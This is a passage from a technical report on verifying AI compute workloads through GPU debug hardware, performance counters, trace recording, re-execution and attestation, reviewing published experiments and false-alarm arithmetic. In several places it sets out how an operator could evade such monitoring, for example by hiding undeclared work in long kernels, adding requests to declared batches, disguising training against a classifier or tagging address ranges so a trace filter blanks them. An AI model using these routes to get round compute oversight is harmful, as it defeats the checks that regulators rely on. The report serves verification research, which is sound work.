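| Log of 10,000 kernels per second, 100 bytes each | 1 MB/s | 86 GB |
| Twenty 8-byte counters, read every millisecond | 160 kB/s | 14 GB |
| Instruction trace of one unit for 1 millisecond per minute | 33 kB/s | 2.9 GB |
| Sampled addresses, one 1 MB summary per minute | 17 kB/s | 1.4 GB |

Short traces at random times look feasible even for a large cluster. With one millisecond per minute from each of 100,000 accelerators, seven decoders at 500 MB per second could keep up. If undeclared work takes up a share *s* of an accelerator's time, the probability that at least one of *n* random recordings will catch it is

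1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ.

For a share of 1 percent, the verifier would need 299 recordings, or about five hours of recording, to have a 95 percent chance of catching it at least once. For a share of 0.1 percent, it would need about 50 hours.

This calculation assumes that the operator cannot predict the recordings, that the undeclared work uses the traced unit, and that a millisecond of trace is enough to recognise it. AMD's tool works best when tracing starts at the beginning of a kernel. But if a verifier chose kernel launches at random, an operator could hide undeclared work in a few long kernels among thousands of short ones, because random selection would probably miss them. A continuous log of all kernels and their running times would make this harder.

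### Recording the numbers in a training run

None of the facilities above is designed to record the numbers that flow through a neural network. Those numbers would take up too much space in raw form, but a chip can reduce them to statistics before sending them out. *Flexible Instrumentation for Live On-Chip Debug of Machine Learning Training on FPGAs* (Noronha, Que et al., 2021) describes circuits for doing this, designed at the University of British Columbia and Imperial College London. FPGAs are chips made of programmable logic like that on the Zynq.

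The group wanted to diagnose training problems that take a long time to appear. In one example, a small network's accuracy dropped sharply after 33 passes through the training data and recovered after 44. Accuracy alone would not have revealed the cause, but statistics from inside the network showed that almost all outputs of the ninth layer had become zero, which also stopped most layers from learning.

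The debug circuit takes a vector of numbers from the training circuit, such as the outputs of a layer, and passes it through a chain of simple units. The first units check which numbers fall within certain ranges and count them. The next ones add, subtract or multiply, and the last one packs the results for transmission. Firmware determines which statistic the chain computes, so the designer can change it during a run without rebuilding the circuit. The paper describes six kinds of statistic:

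- a histogram of the values
- a map of which values are zero
- summary figures such as the mean
- the 15th, 50th and 85th percentiles, which show whether values are growing too large for the chip's number format
- the largest average output in a layer, which in one example fell when the accuracy fell
- the number of invalid values, such as infinities

A layer with a million two-byte outputs produces 2 MB for each input batch, while a histogram of those outputs with 64 four-byte counts takes up 256 bytes, about 8,000 times less. The circuit has no trace buffer and sends its results off the chip immediately, so it takes observations less often if the connection is too slow.

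Noronha and colleagues compared four versions with an earlier, less flexible design. The versions differ mainly in how many ranges they can check at once. The table gives the results for vectors of 64 numbers on an Intel Stratix 10 FPGA.

| Design | Ranges checked at once | Share of the FPGA's logic | Maximum clock speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | – | 5.7% | 216 MHz |
| Version A | 64 | 10.2% | 145 MHz |
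| Version B | 16 | 4.0% | 169 MHz |
| Version C | 4 | 2.5% | 185 MHz |
| Version D | 1 | 2.1% | 177 MHz |

Version A can sort a vector into 64 ranges in one pass, while version D needs 64. The smaller versions therefore observe the network less often, which Noronha and colleagues consider acceptable for long training runs. The area they need rises steeply with wider vectors. For vectors of 128 numbers, version A takes up 36.7 percent of the FPGA and version D takes up 4.3 percent.

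The area and speed figures come from Intel's design software. The graphs of training problems come from separate software models. The paper does not report a training run on an FPGA with the debug circuit attached. It also does not give the clock speed of a training circuit without the debug circuit, so it is unknown how much the debug circuit would slow a real run.

A verifier could learn more about a neural network from such statistics than from instruction addresses, because the statistics describe the network's data. But the designer builds the circuit to reach only certain signals, and whoever controls the firmware decides what it reports. A GPU or TPU vendor would have to add such a circuit before manufacture, and the area it needs may differ considerably from the FPGA results.

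## From hardware events to claims about an AI workload

A performance counter can show that a GPU executed a billion instructions in a second. A rule on AI chips would instead concern facts such as which model ran or how much computation a training run used. To check such facts from counter readings, a verifier needs reference readings for the declared workload and a way to rule out other workloads that would produce the same readings.

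### Reference models for GPU kernels

In *ShadowScope*, Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues (2025) compared GPU kernels with reference models built from performance counters. They wanted to detect an unprivileged attacker who exploits a memory fault in a kernel or disturbs the kernel from another program on the same GPU. They assumed that nobody can tamper with the counters, so the design does not cover a dishonest operator or vendor.

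The method has four steps:

1. The program launches a tiny marker kernel before and after each kernel to be checked. The marker performs atomic compare-and-swap operations, which test and change a memory cell in one indivisible step. Ordinary kernels rarely use them.
2. A thread on the CPU repeatedly reads four counters through Nvidia's CUPTI library: instructions executed, loads from the GPU's main memory, stores to it, and compare-and-swap operations. The Tesla V100 has 80 compute units, so each reading consists of 320 numbers.
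3. Software cuts the record wherever the compare-and-swap count jumps, which gives one segment per kernel. The markers can also transmit the kernel's input size and thread layout, so that the checker picks the right reference.
4. The checker slides each segment along a reference recorded in a trusted run and looks for the best match. A correlation above 0.8 counts as a match. The checker raises an alarm only after four mismatches in a row.

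Checking each kernel separately keeps a delay in one kernel from distorting the comparison for the others. For each test program, Almusaddar and colleagues recorded 100 runs to build the reference, 100 normal runs and 100 runs under attack. For the two memory attacks, they used counters for memory reads and cache requests instead.

| Attack | GPU | Programs | Attacks detected (average) | False alarms (average) | False alarms (worst program) |
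|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow that redirects a kernel | Tesla V100 | 7 | 96% | 9% | 25% |
| Skipping a layer of a neural network | Tesla V100 | 4 | 95% | 2% | 4% |
| Rowhammer (rapid memory accesses meant to flip bits nearby) | RTX 4060 | 7 | 100% | 4% | 12% |
| Slowdown through forced memory refreshes | RTX 4060 | 7 | 100% | 4% | 12% |

The worst program, a sorting routine, also had the lowest detection rate for buffer overflows, at 87 percent. Some of its kernels finish before the software has taken 20 readings, which leaves too few for a reliable comparison. Other jobs on the same GPU also interfere with the readings. When a small vector-addition program ran beside the image-recognition network AlexNet, AlexNet's similarity to the baseline fell from 0.982 to 0.897.

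Almusaddar and colleagues give no overhead figure for this software version, but say profiling can distort short kernels. The 4.6 percent overhead in the paper's abstract is for ShadowScope+, a proposed circuit that compares the counts on the GPU itself. They simulated it on a model of the GTX 480, a GPU from 2010 with 15 compute units. The slowdown ranged from 0.4 to 9.2 percent, and the circuit added about 0.03 percent to the chip's area.

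The tests show that reference models can work on real GPUs, at least when the programs are known and the owner is honest. A verifier who wants to know how much computation a chip did would need more than an ordinary correlation, which ignores scale. If the reference readings are 10, 40, 20 and 30 million instructions, a run with 20, 80, 40 and 60 million correlates with them perfectly, although it did twice the work. This is an inference from the arithmetic. The verifier could avoid the problem by also comparing totals.

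### Finding the first difference between two traces

Accelerator designers compare traces in more detail. In *A Highly Configurable Hardware/Software Stack for DNN Inference Acceleration*, Banerjee, Burns and colleagues (2021) worked with several versions of VTA, an open design for running neural networks, including a simple software model, a cycle-accurate simulation of the circuit, and programmable chips. When a test failed on one version, they reran it on all of them with tracing on, then looked for the first point where the failing trace diverged from a passing one.

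Suppose a matrix product contains 40 where it should contain 42. The traces from the two versions agree on the first 611 writes to on-chip memory, but write 612 stores 5 instead of 7. The designers now know which unit to examine, whereas from the final result alone they would have known only that something was wrong. Because the versions run at different speeds, the designers have to compare states that should be the same in both, such as the contents of a memory after each instruction. Banerjee and colleagues found the method very effective and used it to find wiring errors in the arithmetic unit.

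Unlike a verifier, they could repeat the run under the same conditions and started from a known failure. A dishonest operator would submit a trace with a plausible result. A verifier would need the operator to commit to the program, inputs and trace, for example by handing over their hashes, before the operator learns which part the verifier will check. The verifier would also have to produce the reference trace independently and choose which states to trace, since an operator who chose them could leave out the ones that differ.

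Harmless differences are another difficulty. If two honest runs differ in the last digit of an early result, the first divergence no longer indicates a fault. *First-Generation Inference Accelerator Deployment at Facebook* (Anderson, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes how Facebook's engineers dealt with this when they introduced accelerator cards from an outside vendor. They used CPU versions of the vendor's operations that gave the same results down to the last bit. They therefore did not have to decide how much error to tolerate, which is hard in a large network because errors build up until any bound on them is meaningless. But they had to repeat the validation for every software release, and the vendor supplied the reference code they worked from.

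### Why identical jobs give different numbers

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits can get two different results for 100 + 0.4 + 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 at both steps and gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101.

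A GPU splits each long sum into parts and adds them in parallel. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) attributes most differences between runs to how the GPU splits and adds these sums. The matrix engines in each GPU generation add their inputs in a fixed order, which differs between generations. Software chooses the order of the remaining additions based on its version and the shape of the matrices. That shape depends partly on the batch size, the number of requests the GPU processes together. The same prompt can therefore give slightly different numbers on a busy server than on a quiet one, although each result is reproducible under the same conditions.

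Real randomness arises when several groups of threads add their partial sums to one memory cell in whatever order they finish. In Cankaya's tests, this happened only with certain kernels for models that store their weights as small integers. One such model, Qwen3 8B, gave identical results with one kernel but varying results with another.

Cankaya ran language models with unmodified versions of two common programs, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers. Repeated runs matched exactly as long as the GPU model, software, weight format and division of work among GPUs stayed the same. In one comparison with ten runs per GPU, two variants of the A100 matched each other exactly, as did two variants of the H100 and the H200. The A100 results differed from those of the H100.

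### Re-executing a sample of the work

This reproducibility lets a verifier check a declared result by recomputing it. The operator has to record the GPU model, the exact weights, the division of work among GPUs, the software versions and the batch size at each step. Storing every intermediate number would take too much space, so Cankaya suggests storing a hash of one set of numbers from late in the computation. A change to the weights or the input would almost certainly change the hash.

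A verifier without the same GPUs can use Cankaya's emulator, which runs on ordinary CPUs and imitates each rounding step. For one type of layer in the model Qwen3-4B, it matched every intermediate value on A100, L40, L40S and H100 GPUs. For an attention layer with 4,000 tokens (words or word fragments), it matched all 71 million values on an A100. It also reproduced complete passes through the model's 36 layers. The remaining mismatches occurred with short inputs on the H100, where Nvidia's software sometimes selects a proprietary kernel. With 100 tokens, 37.9 percent of the values from one matrix multiplication differed.

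An approximate comparison is much weaker than an exact one. When Cankaya replayed A100 runs on an H100, a wrong weight format produced 26.7 times the ordinary difference between the GPUs, while a wrong batch size produced only 1.08 times that difference, which is too small to notice. Batch size matters because an operator could hide work by adding undeclared requests to a declared batch. Even exact re-execution might miss this with long prompts, because above about 4,000 tokens the batch size no longer affected the results of reading a prompt. The content of the other requests in the batch never affected the results.

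The verifier needs to check only a random sample of the operator's records. If the operator misreports 0.1 percent of them, a random sample of 3,200 has a 96 percent chance of including at least one false record, by the same formula as for random trace recordings.

Cankaya estimates the cost from the usual approximation that a model with *N* active parameters needs 2*NT* operations to process *T* tokens. For 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each and 100 billion parameters, this gives

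2 × 10¹¹ × 3,200 × 6,000 ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations.

Spread over a day, the work would take about three large server CPUs running at 60 percent of peak speed, or at least 30 with the overhead of emulation. By the same calculation, the paper's most demanding case, 32,000 requests of 100,000 tokens each, would take about 460 CPUs, or 4,600 with emulation. The paper gives a figure of 275 before emulation, apparently assuming peak speed.

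All these tests concern inference, the use of a finished model. Cankaya did not test training, which often adds partial sums in a random order during the backward pass, the stage that computes how to change the weights. However, Cankaya notes that kernels that add in a fixed order exist and that leading developers already prefer them.

### Combining hardware events with recomputed outputs

Re-execution can confirm the work an operator has recorded, but it cannot reveal work the operator left out. Trace and counters cover whatever ran on the observed circuits, declared or not, but they would hardly change if the operator used different weights.

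Suppose an operator declares that one accelerator performed 2 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour. The verifier recomputes a random sample of the declared work, and every hash matches. If the counters show 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, a third of the work is missing from the declaration. The reason might be harmless, such as padding or a failed job that the operator restarted, but the verifier now knows which hour to ask about. If the counters matched the declaration but some hashes did not, the verifier would suspect that the operator used different weights or software from those declared.

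Each kind of evidence also helps check the other. A kernel log can show which kernels ran and the shapes of their inputs, which may let the verifier confirm the reported batch size. A correct hash shows that someone did the declared computation, even if the vendor's counters give false readings, but it does not show which chip did it, because a chip of the same generation elsewhere could have produced the same numbers. Nobody appears to have tested this combination on AI accelerators, so its benefits are inferred from the separate experiments.

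### One matrix multiplication in training and inference

Multiplying two 4096-by-4096 matrices takes 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions for each of the 4096² entries in the result. The total is

2 × 4096³ ≈ 1.37 × 10¹¹ operations.

One matrix, *W*, might hold the weights of a layer, and the other, *X*, the layer's inputs for 4,096 tokens. A chatbot computes *Y* = *XW* when it reads a long prompt. A model in training computes the same product in its forward pass. Training then needs two more products, where *G* describes how the model's error depends on *Y*:

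| Product | Use | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| *XW* | Output of the layer, in training and inference | 1.37 × 10¹¹ |
| *GWᵀ* | Corrections passed back to the previous layer, in training | 1.37 × 10¹¹ |
| *XᵀG* | Corrections to the layer's weights, in training | 1.37 × 10¹¹ |

A count of 1.37 × 10¹¹ fits all three products. A count of 4.12 × 10¹¹ fits one training step for this layer, but also three prompts. To separate training from inference, the verifier needs evidence beyond the count:

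- A kernel log with timestamps would show whether the program went through the layers in order and then back in reverse.
- Training has to keep *X* until the backward pass, so memory use rises and falls with each step.
- Training changes the 16.8 million weights in *W*, while inference leaves them alone. Hashes of the weights before and after the run would show this.
- When several accelerators train copies of a model together, they combine their corrections over the links between them.

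None of these signs is conclusive. Some fine-tuning methods leave *W* unchanged and train small additional matrices, so the verifier would have to hash those too. Matching hashes would also prove little if the operator had trained a second copy of the weights elsewhere in memory.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether much coarser signals are enough to recognise training. Once per second, they read nine values available from Nvidia GPUs, including power draw, temperature, memory use and traffic to the host. They collected 1,404 runs on nine GPU models and trained a classifier to distinguish training from other work. It was right 98.2 percent of the time and mistook other work for training 3.06 percent of the time. It works partly because the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training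 uses about three times as much energy per token as inference.

The classifier did worse on disguised training, detecting between 43 and 87 percent of it when the disguises exploited knowledge of an earlier classifier and were new to the current one. The results also depend on counters that the operator cannot falsify. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) notes that current GPUs provide little trusted telemetry, and explores timing and memory measurements that might indicate real activity even when the host and GPU are untrusted. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that the signatures of training and inference may become harder to tell apart as the two workloads grow more alike.

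### Evidence for four claims

The evidence a verifier needs depends on the claim. The table below synthesizes the experiments so far, but nobody has demonstrated a full set of evidence for any row on a large cluster.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Contribution of hardware events | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| This kernel ran | Attested hash of the loaded code, and a run that matches its reference model | Instruction order or event counts | Different code can cause the same events |
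| This model ran | Hash of the weights, recorded inputs and settings, and re-execution of a sample | Kernel log and input shapes | Unrecorded work |
| This was inference | An account of all work on the chip, and evidence that no weights changed | Order of kernels, memory use, traffic between chips | Outputs may later serve as training data |
| Total training compute stayed below a limit | A list of all chips, operation counts for the whole period, and a way to assign work to training runs | Operation counts and timestamps | Missing chips, or one run declared as several |

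For the second claim, counters alone might at least identify the family of model. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses them to check models without seeing their weights, and its code repository, published by sept-usc, lists tests on the RTX 4090, RTX 5080 and H100. Rahman and Tajdari put the method's accuracy at 87 to 93 percent and its overhead at 1,200 to 5,300 percent, because it relies on a profiler Nvidia built for debugging kernels. A job that normally takes an hour would take between 13 and 54 hours, so an operator could allow this only for short tests.

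The claim about total compute is the hardest to verify. Training a model with *N* active parameters on *T* tokens takes about 6*NT* operations, 2*NT* for the forward pass and 4*NT* for the backward pass. A model with 10¹² active parameters trained on 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens would need 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under a limit of 10²⁶. Another 2 × 10¹² tokens would put it over the limit. If a run used 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations and the verifier's list omitted one chip in ten, the measured total would be 0.99 × 10²⁶, and the run would appear to comply.

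A rule must also define which work counts. Developers often let a model generate answers, score them, and train on the best ones. On the hardware, generating these answers is inference and looks the same as generating answers for customers. To tell the two apart, the verifier would have to follow the answers after they leave the chip.

Hardware events cannot reveal the purpose of a computation. The same kernels could train a model to design medicines or poisons, with the same number of operations and the same memory traffic. Evidence about purpose has to come from the data, the finished model, or the people who ordered the run.

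### False alarms across 10,000 chips

Even a very accurate check produces many false alarms if a verifier repeats it often enough. If a verifier checks 10,000 chips every second, it makes

10,000 × 86,400 = 864 million checks per day.

At 864 million checks per day, a false alarm rate of one in a million would produce 864 false alarms per day. Reducing that to one per day would require a rate of about one in a billion.

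The published methods are far from this. The next table applies measured error rates to the same 10,000 chips, assuming that all of them are doing permitted work and that the rates would hold for them. The intervals are illustrative.

| Check | False-alarm rate | Interval | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical check | 0.0001% | 1 second | 864 |
| Rahman and Tajdari's classifier | 3.06% | 30 seconds | 881,280 |
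| ShadowScope, skipped layers | 2% | 1 hour | 4,800 |

Small tests also cannot establish very low false-alarm rates. Several ShadowScope programs caused no false alarms in 100 normal runs, but a check with a true false-alarm rate of 3 percent would produce the same result about one time in 20. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million runs without a false alarm.

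A verifier can lower the false-alarm rate by raising the threshold, as Rahman and Tajdari suggest for cloud providers, but will then miss more violations. It can also require several alarms in a row. If a check wrongly rejects 10 percent of segments and the errors are independent, the probability of four errors in a row is 0.01 percent. But errors on the same chip are rarely independent. An unusual but permitted job could trigger the alarm every second for as long as it runs.

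The verifier could instead use hardware events as a first check that needs little compute, and investigate each alarm by re-execution. If each alarm requires recomputing one batch of 64 requests at 6,000 tokens each, then with Cankaya's assumption of 100 billion active parameters, it takes 7.7 × 10¹⁶ operations. At an assumed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, two GPUs of the right type could handle 864 alarms per day. Handling 881,280 alarms per day would take about 2,000 GPUs, a fifth as many as the verifier is monitoring. The operator would also need to have recorded the inputs, and the method is still untested for training.

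Software updates could cause the largest bursts of false alarms, because the chips' events may no longer match the old reference models. If an update changed the events on all 10,000 chips and the new reference model arrived a day late, the verifier could receive up to 864 million false alarms that day.

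## Who may switch debug hardware on, and what it exposes

A verifier needs someone to allow evidence to leave the chip. Security engineers normally try to stop such data from leaving once a chip is in service, because signals that show what the chip did can also reveal keys, firmware and possibly details of an AI model. Whoever controls the debug hardware therefore decides both what a verifier can check and how much of the workload owner's information is exposed.

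### What a trace gives away

Backer and colleagues list five kinds of asset on a typical SoC: cryptographic keys, the chip's unique identity, calibration data, paid-for media and proprietary firmware. These belong to different firms, but ordinary trace hardware exposes them to anyone who can use it. An engineer from the operating-system vendor, for example, might be able to record the instructions executed by another firm's firmware and reconstruct the firmware from them.

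*Fine-Grained Access Management in Reconfigurable Scan Networks* (Baranowski, Kochte and Wunderlich, 2015) cites successful attacks that used the JTAG port to pirate satellite television, bypass copy protection, unlock services on mobile phones and retrieve encryption keys.

The risk to an AI model depends on which debug or trace feature is switched on. A debugger that can read an accelerator's memory could copy the weights. A control-flow trace of a matrix multiplication contains none of the numbers being multiplied, but a kernel log can reveal the shapes of the matrices and so the sizes of the model's layers. Counters can also leak information. *NVBleed* (2025), which studies attacks through the links between Nvidia GPUs, cites eight earlier papers on leaks through performance monitoring tools. A competitor might use the counter readings that the Wave method uses to learn about an unreleased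 model.

### Locks on the debug port

The simplest control is a fuse, a memory cell that the manufacturer can program only once. Manufacturers often use fuses to disable the debug port, or some of its commands, after factory testing. A few cut the port off with a wafer saw. Baranowski and colleagues consider complete removal unacceptable for modern SoCs, because someone needs at least limited access throughout the chip's life. A verifier also could not reopen such a port.

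Manufacturers can instead tie access to the chip's life-cycle state, such as development, production or service. For example, a car maker needs full access during assembly but gives workshops only limited access, to stop them from tuning the engine without permission. This works poorly for a verifier because it restricts access most when the chip is in service.

Authenticated unlocking restricts debug access to authorized users. With a password, the debugger sends a fixed secret, which an eavesdropper can reuse. In a challenge-response scheme, the chip sends a new number each time, and the debugger must use a secret key to return the correct answer. A server can hold the key so that the engineer never sees it. Some servers also issue tokens for a limited number of accesses, which might suit inspections. For example, a verifier could receive enough for ten recordings.

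After authenticating a party, the chip must still restrict it to the instruments it may use. Baranowski and colleagues assign a set of authorised parties to every protected instrument. For example, the integrator might be allowed to use the scan chains and the trace buffer, and a verifier only the trace buffer. Their design puts a small lock in front of each instrument and can open any combination of 256 instruments with an added delay of 788 clock cycles, or 79 microseconds at 10 MHz.

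Vafaei, Saha and colleagues, in *Cultivating Security*, use certificates with five privilege levels. They designed the levels for chips with a security engine, a separate processor that guards keys and other secrets:

- Level 0 is for the owners of licensed cores, who can use special services such as reading a watermark hidden in their design.
- Level 1 gives full access to the security engine, apart from those special services.
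- Level 2 allows debugging of the ordinary processor, whose software can still send requests to the security engine.
- Level 3 cuts off these requests too.
- Level 4 adds restrictions on the ordinary part of the chip, such as a ban on reading the system bus directly.

A circuit beside the debug registers blocks any command that the certificate does not permit. In a prototype based on the RISC-V core CVA6, the additions increased the area by 0.8 percent. The paper reports a 2 percent increase in power, although the increase appears to be nearly 3 percent based on its component figures. A verifier would probably need a version of level 4 that allowed trace but not halting or memory access. One authority issues all the certificates, so the other parties would have to trust whoever runs it.

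### Tagging secrets and filtering the trace

Privilege levels control access to whole facilities. Backer and colleagues designed a system that controls access to individual values, so that several firms could use the same trace hardware without seeing each other's secrets.

The owner of each asset gives it a tag with one bit for each registered debugger. A read-only table on the chip stores the tag with the asset's address range. The debugger then has to authenticate itself before the chip releases any trace:

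1. The debugger asks to unlock the port, and the chip replies with a challenge.
2. The chip also computes its own response with a physical unclonable function, a circuit whose responses depend on tiny manufacturing variations and therefore differ from chip to chip.
3. The debugger logs in to a server that the integrator runs, and passes on the challenge. The server holds responses recorded earlier, along with a secret key for the chip.
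4. The server returns the recorded response, the debugger's identifier, and a hash of both computed with the secret key.
5. The chip checks the hash, so a debugger cannot substitute a more privileged identifier. It unlocks the port if the recorded response is close enough to its own.

During tracing, a filter looks up each value's address in the table. It passes the value on if the tag permits this debugger to receive it, and otherwise sends zeros. Suppose an encryption key at addresses FFF00000 to FFF00003 has the tag 0001. The debugger with the identifier 0001 receives the key, while the debugger with the identifier 0100 receives zeros in its place but still gets the rest of the trace.

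The group estimates the overhead at 6 percent of the area and power of an ARM9 processor, a 1990s design. The additions occupy about 0.07 square millimetres. Authentication accounts for 63 percent of this area, the table for 36 percent and the filter for 0.5 percent. The overhead would be a much smaller share of a modern accelerator, but the table would grow with the number of protected address ranges. *Secure and Flexible Trace-Based Debugging of Systems-on-Chip*, an article on the same approach, reports a working prototype on programmable logic and estimates for a manufactured chip.

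The design assumes that only the integrator is trustworthy, and that rogue debuggers may have inside knowledge of the chip but do not collude. If one debugger is allowed to see the first half of a secret and another the second half, they could combine their traces. For an AI accelerator, the vendor would take the integrator's place and run the server. A vendor that sided with the operator could give the verifier an identifier that hides incriminating values.

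The table also protects addresses rather than the information stored at them, so if a program copies a key to an address outside the table, the filter would presumably let the copy through. Backer and colleagues leave runtime tracking of assets to future work.

A verifier, by contrast, would worry that the filter hides too much. An operator who could tag any address range might put undeclared work in a protected one, and the verifier would see only zeros. The parties would have to agree on the table in advance, and the filter would have to report how many values it had blanked. Both points are inferences, since the design was meant to protect secrets from debuggers, not to produce evidence.

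### Counters and debugging in confidential-computing mode

Confidential computing protects data while a program is using it. On the CPU, the program runs in a virtual machine whose memory the hardware encrypts, and the host's operating system does not have the keys. Nvidia has extended this protection to its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) lists the protected data as the model's weights and intermediate results, the users' prompts and the generated text. The protection applies on the CPU, in GPU memory and on the links between chips.

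Full confidential mode closes most of the routes a verifier might use. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that a GPU in this mode disables JTAG and its performance counters, because an attacker could use the counters to infer what the GPU is doing. Data-centre staff normally manage servers through a small separate computer that can read the GPU's temperature, inventory data and performance counters. In confidential mode, this computer can read only anonymous information on the card's health.

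ShadowScope needs the counters, so it cannot work in full confidential mode. Some of the coarser signals that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses, such as temperature, might still be available as health information, but nobody appears to have tested the classifier in this mode.

Developers still need counters to optimise their programs, so Nvidia offers a mode called CC-DevTools. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that encryption stays on in this mode and the counters are available. An Nvidia developer page instead describes it as a partial mode "with security protections disabled". The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, so an operator with valuable weights should probably not rely on the mode to protect them.

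According to Nvidia's release notes, a GPU in CC-DevTools mode also fails attestation, and it accepts work without waiting for attestation, whereas in full confidential mode it waits. A verifier can therefore have a GPU that passes attestation or one with readable counters, but not both. This seems to be Nvidia's choice rather than a physical limit, since the counters are still on the chip. Nvidia might be able to add a mode in which the GPU signs selected totals without showing the counters to the host, though it has not announced one.

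Outsiders can check little of this. Nvidia has not published full specifications, so *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) draws on scattered sources to reconstruct how the Hopper system works.

### Whether attestation reports the debug state

Nvidia's attestation reports whether a GPU's debug facilities are enabled or disabled, in a field that Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists as "dbgstat". Another field shows whether secure boot is on, and a third shows whether the measurements of the GPU's firmware and settings match the reference values. *nvSwitch Claims* lists the same debug field for the switch chips that connect GPUs.

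A single on-or-off value is useful to a customer who wants to know that nobody can look inside. A verifier who relies on trace needs more detail, such as which facilities are on, how the filters are configured, and who receives the output.

The reports for Intel processors are slightly more detailed. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for attesting a confidential virtual machine together with its Nvidia GPUs. The draft, by engineers from Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia, has one field for debug mode, in which the host can read the virtual machine's private memory, and another for permission to use performance monitoring. An outsider can therefore distinguish a machine that allows performance counters from one that exposes its private memory.

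Kostal and colleagues also warn that the result describes the system only at the moment it collects the evidence. A report at noon that debug is off does not show that it was still off at one o'clock. The verifier could request new reports at random times, each with a fresh number, as in *TRACES*.

The vendor also plays a large part in checking the reports from its own chips. Nvidia's cloud service compares the GPU's evidence with reference values and signs the result. The GPU results in the format by Kostal and colleagues also come from Nvidia's verifier.

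### Releasing a verdict only

The chip itself could compare a run with the reference model and report only whether they match, so nobody outside would see the trace. The attack monitor of Backer and colleagues does this for software. The verifier would have to trust the comparison circuit, and would have no evidence to re-examine if the result were disputed.

Even yes-or-no verdicts can reveal secrets if the verifier chooses the reference models. Each verdict can halve the number of possibilities, so 20 well-chosen models could single out one possibility among about a million. An operator would so want to approve the reference models in advance and limit how often the verifier can change them.

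### Signing the trace

A signature lets a verifier detect changes to a trace after the chip has signed it, but it does not hide the contents. Encryption would hide the trace from third parties, although the verifier would still see all of it.

Researchers have built systems for small processors that let a verifier check which path a program took. *C-FLAT* (2016) condenses the path into a fingerprint and reports it to the verifier, using Arm's TrustZone to protect the process. *ENOLA* (2025) addresses the large amount of data such schemes have to send, and it also relies on an isolated part of the processor for its security.

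The nearest equivalent for GPUs is *WarpGuard*, by Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues (2026). The group, mostly from Nvidia, worked with a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices. They insert logging code into both the CPU program and the GPU kernels. Whenever a warp enters a new block of code, one of its threads writes a 16-byte record of the block, the warp and the active threads, so one record can cover up to 32 threads.

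WarpGuard also records a hash of each kernel, its number of threads, and the point in the CPU program that launched it. These records help detect attacks that use only legitimate programs. For example, an attacker could make a robot run its navigation model when it should be looking for obstacles. The navigation kernel would follow its own control-flow graph, but the record would show that it was launched from the wrong point in the CPU program. In a test, WarpGuard also detected a published attack that redirects a kernel by overwriting a return address.

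The system assumes that the operating system, the GPU drivers and Nvidia's runtime software are honest, so a dishonest operator could forge the records. The GPU also holds records in its memory until it sends them to the host in batches, and Lindenmeier and colleagues acknowledge that this gives only a probabilistic guarantee. They used software because they knew of no public hardware trace facility for GPUs comparable to CoreSight. AMD's thread trace comes close, but its decoder and controls are meant for developers, and its documentation doesn't describe any signature.

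If the trace unit signed its own output, the verifier would no longer have to trust the host software, but the chip would need a private signing key. Ruiloba Portilla (2025) points out in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* that anyone who extracts such a key can forge attestations. They could also forge signed traces.

### Aggregating counters

A chip could release only each counter's total over a long period. A counter read every millisecond gives 3.6 million values per hour, which may reveal the timing of a model's layers. An hourly total is a single value that hides most of this detail. It might be enough to check a limit on computation, but it would do little to show which program ran.

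If software on the host adds up the readings, the operator can change the total, and the software still has access to every individual reading. A circuit on the GPU could avoid both problems if it added up the readings and signed the total. Current GPUs have the counters, but no vendor appears to offer such signed totals.

### Requiring several parties to unlock

The vendor, the operator and the verifier could each hold a signing key, with the chip opening its trace unit only for commands signed by all three. Each command would specify the facility, the duration and the recipient, and contain a fresh number from the chip. This would stop any party from opening the unit alone, but would not limit what the trace reveals once the unit is open.

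The number of signatures required determines who can block an inspection. If the chip needs signatures from the operator, the vendor and the verifier, the operator can refuse. If any two are enough, the vendor and the verifier can open the trace unit without the operator's consent, which the operator might reasonably call a backdoor.

No one appears to have built debug hardware that several parties must unlock together. The designs by Baranowski and colleagues and by Backer and colleagues give different parties different permissions, but each party unlocks its own access. The table compares the four methods.

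| Method | What it protects | Whom the verifier must trust | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict from the chip | Nearly all details of the run | The maker of the comparison circuit and the author of the reference model | Simulated designs, including ShadowScope+ for GPUs |
| Signed trace | The trace against later changes, but not its secrecy | The maker of the trace unit and whoever protects the signing key | Prototypes on microcontrollers; a software version for GPUs without protection from the operator |
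| Aggregated counters | The timing and order of operations | The maker of the counters and whoever adds them up | Counters on current GPUs, but apparently no signed totals |
| Shared unlocking | Access to the debug hardware | The maker of the lock, and enough key holders to prevent misuse | Apparently nothing for debug hardware |

The methods can be combined. For example, three parties could unlock a comparison circuit that releases a signed verdict once an hour. The operator would reveal very little, but the verifier would depend heavily on the vendor, which would probably design the lock, the comparison circuit and the signing hardware. A full signed trace would let the verifier repeat the comparison, but the operator would have to disclose much more.

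## Use in rules on AI chips when the parties distrust one another

A signed trace from a GPU might satisfy the company that owns the GPU but give a rival government little assurance, because that government may not trust those who designed the chip, wrote its firmware or hold its keys.

### Who could falsify the evidence

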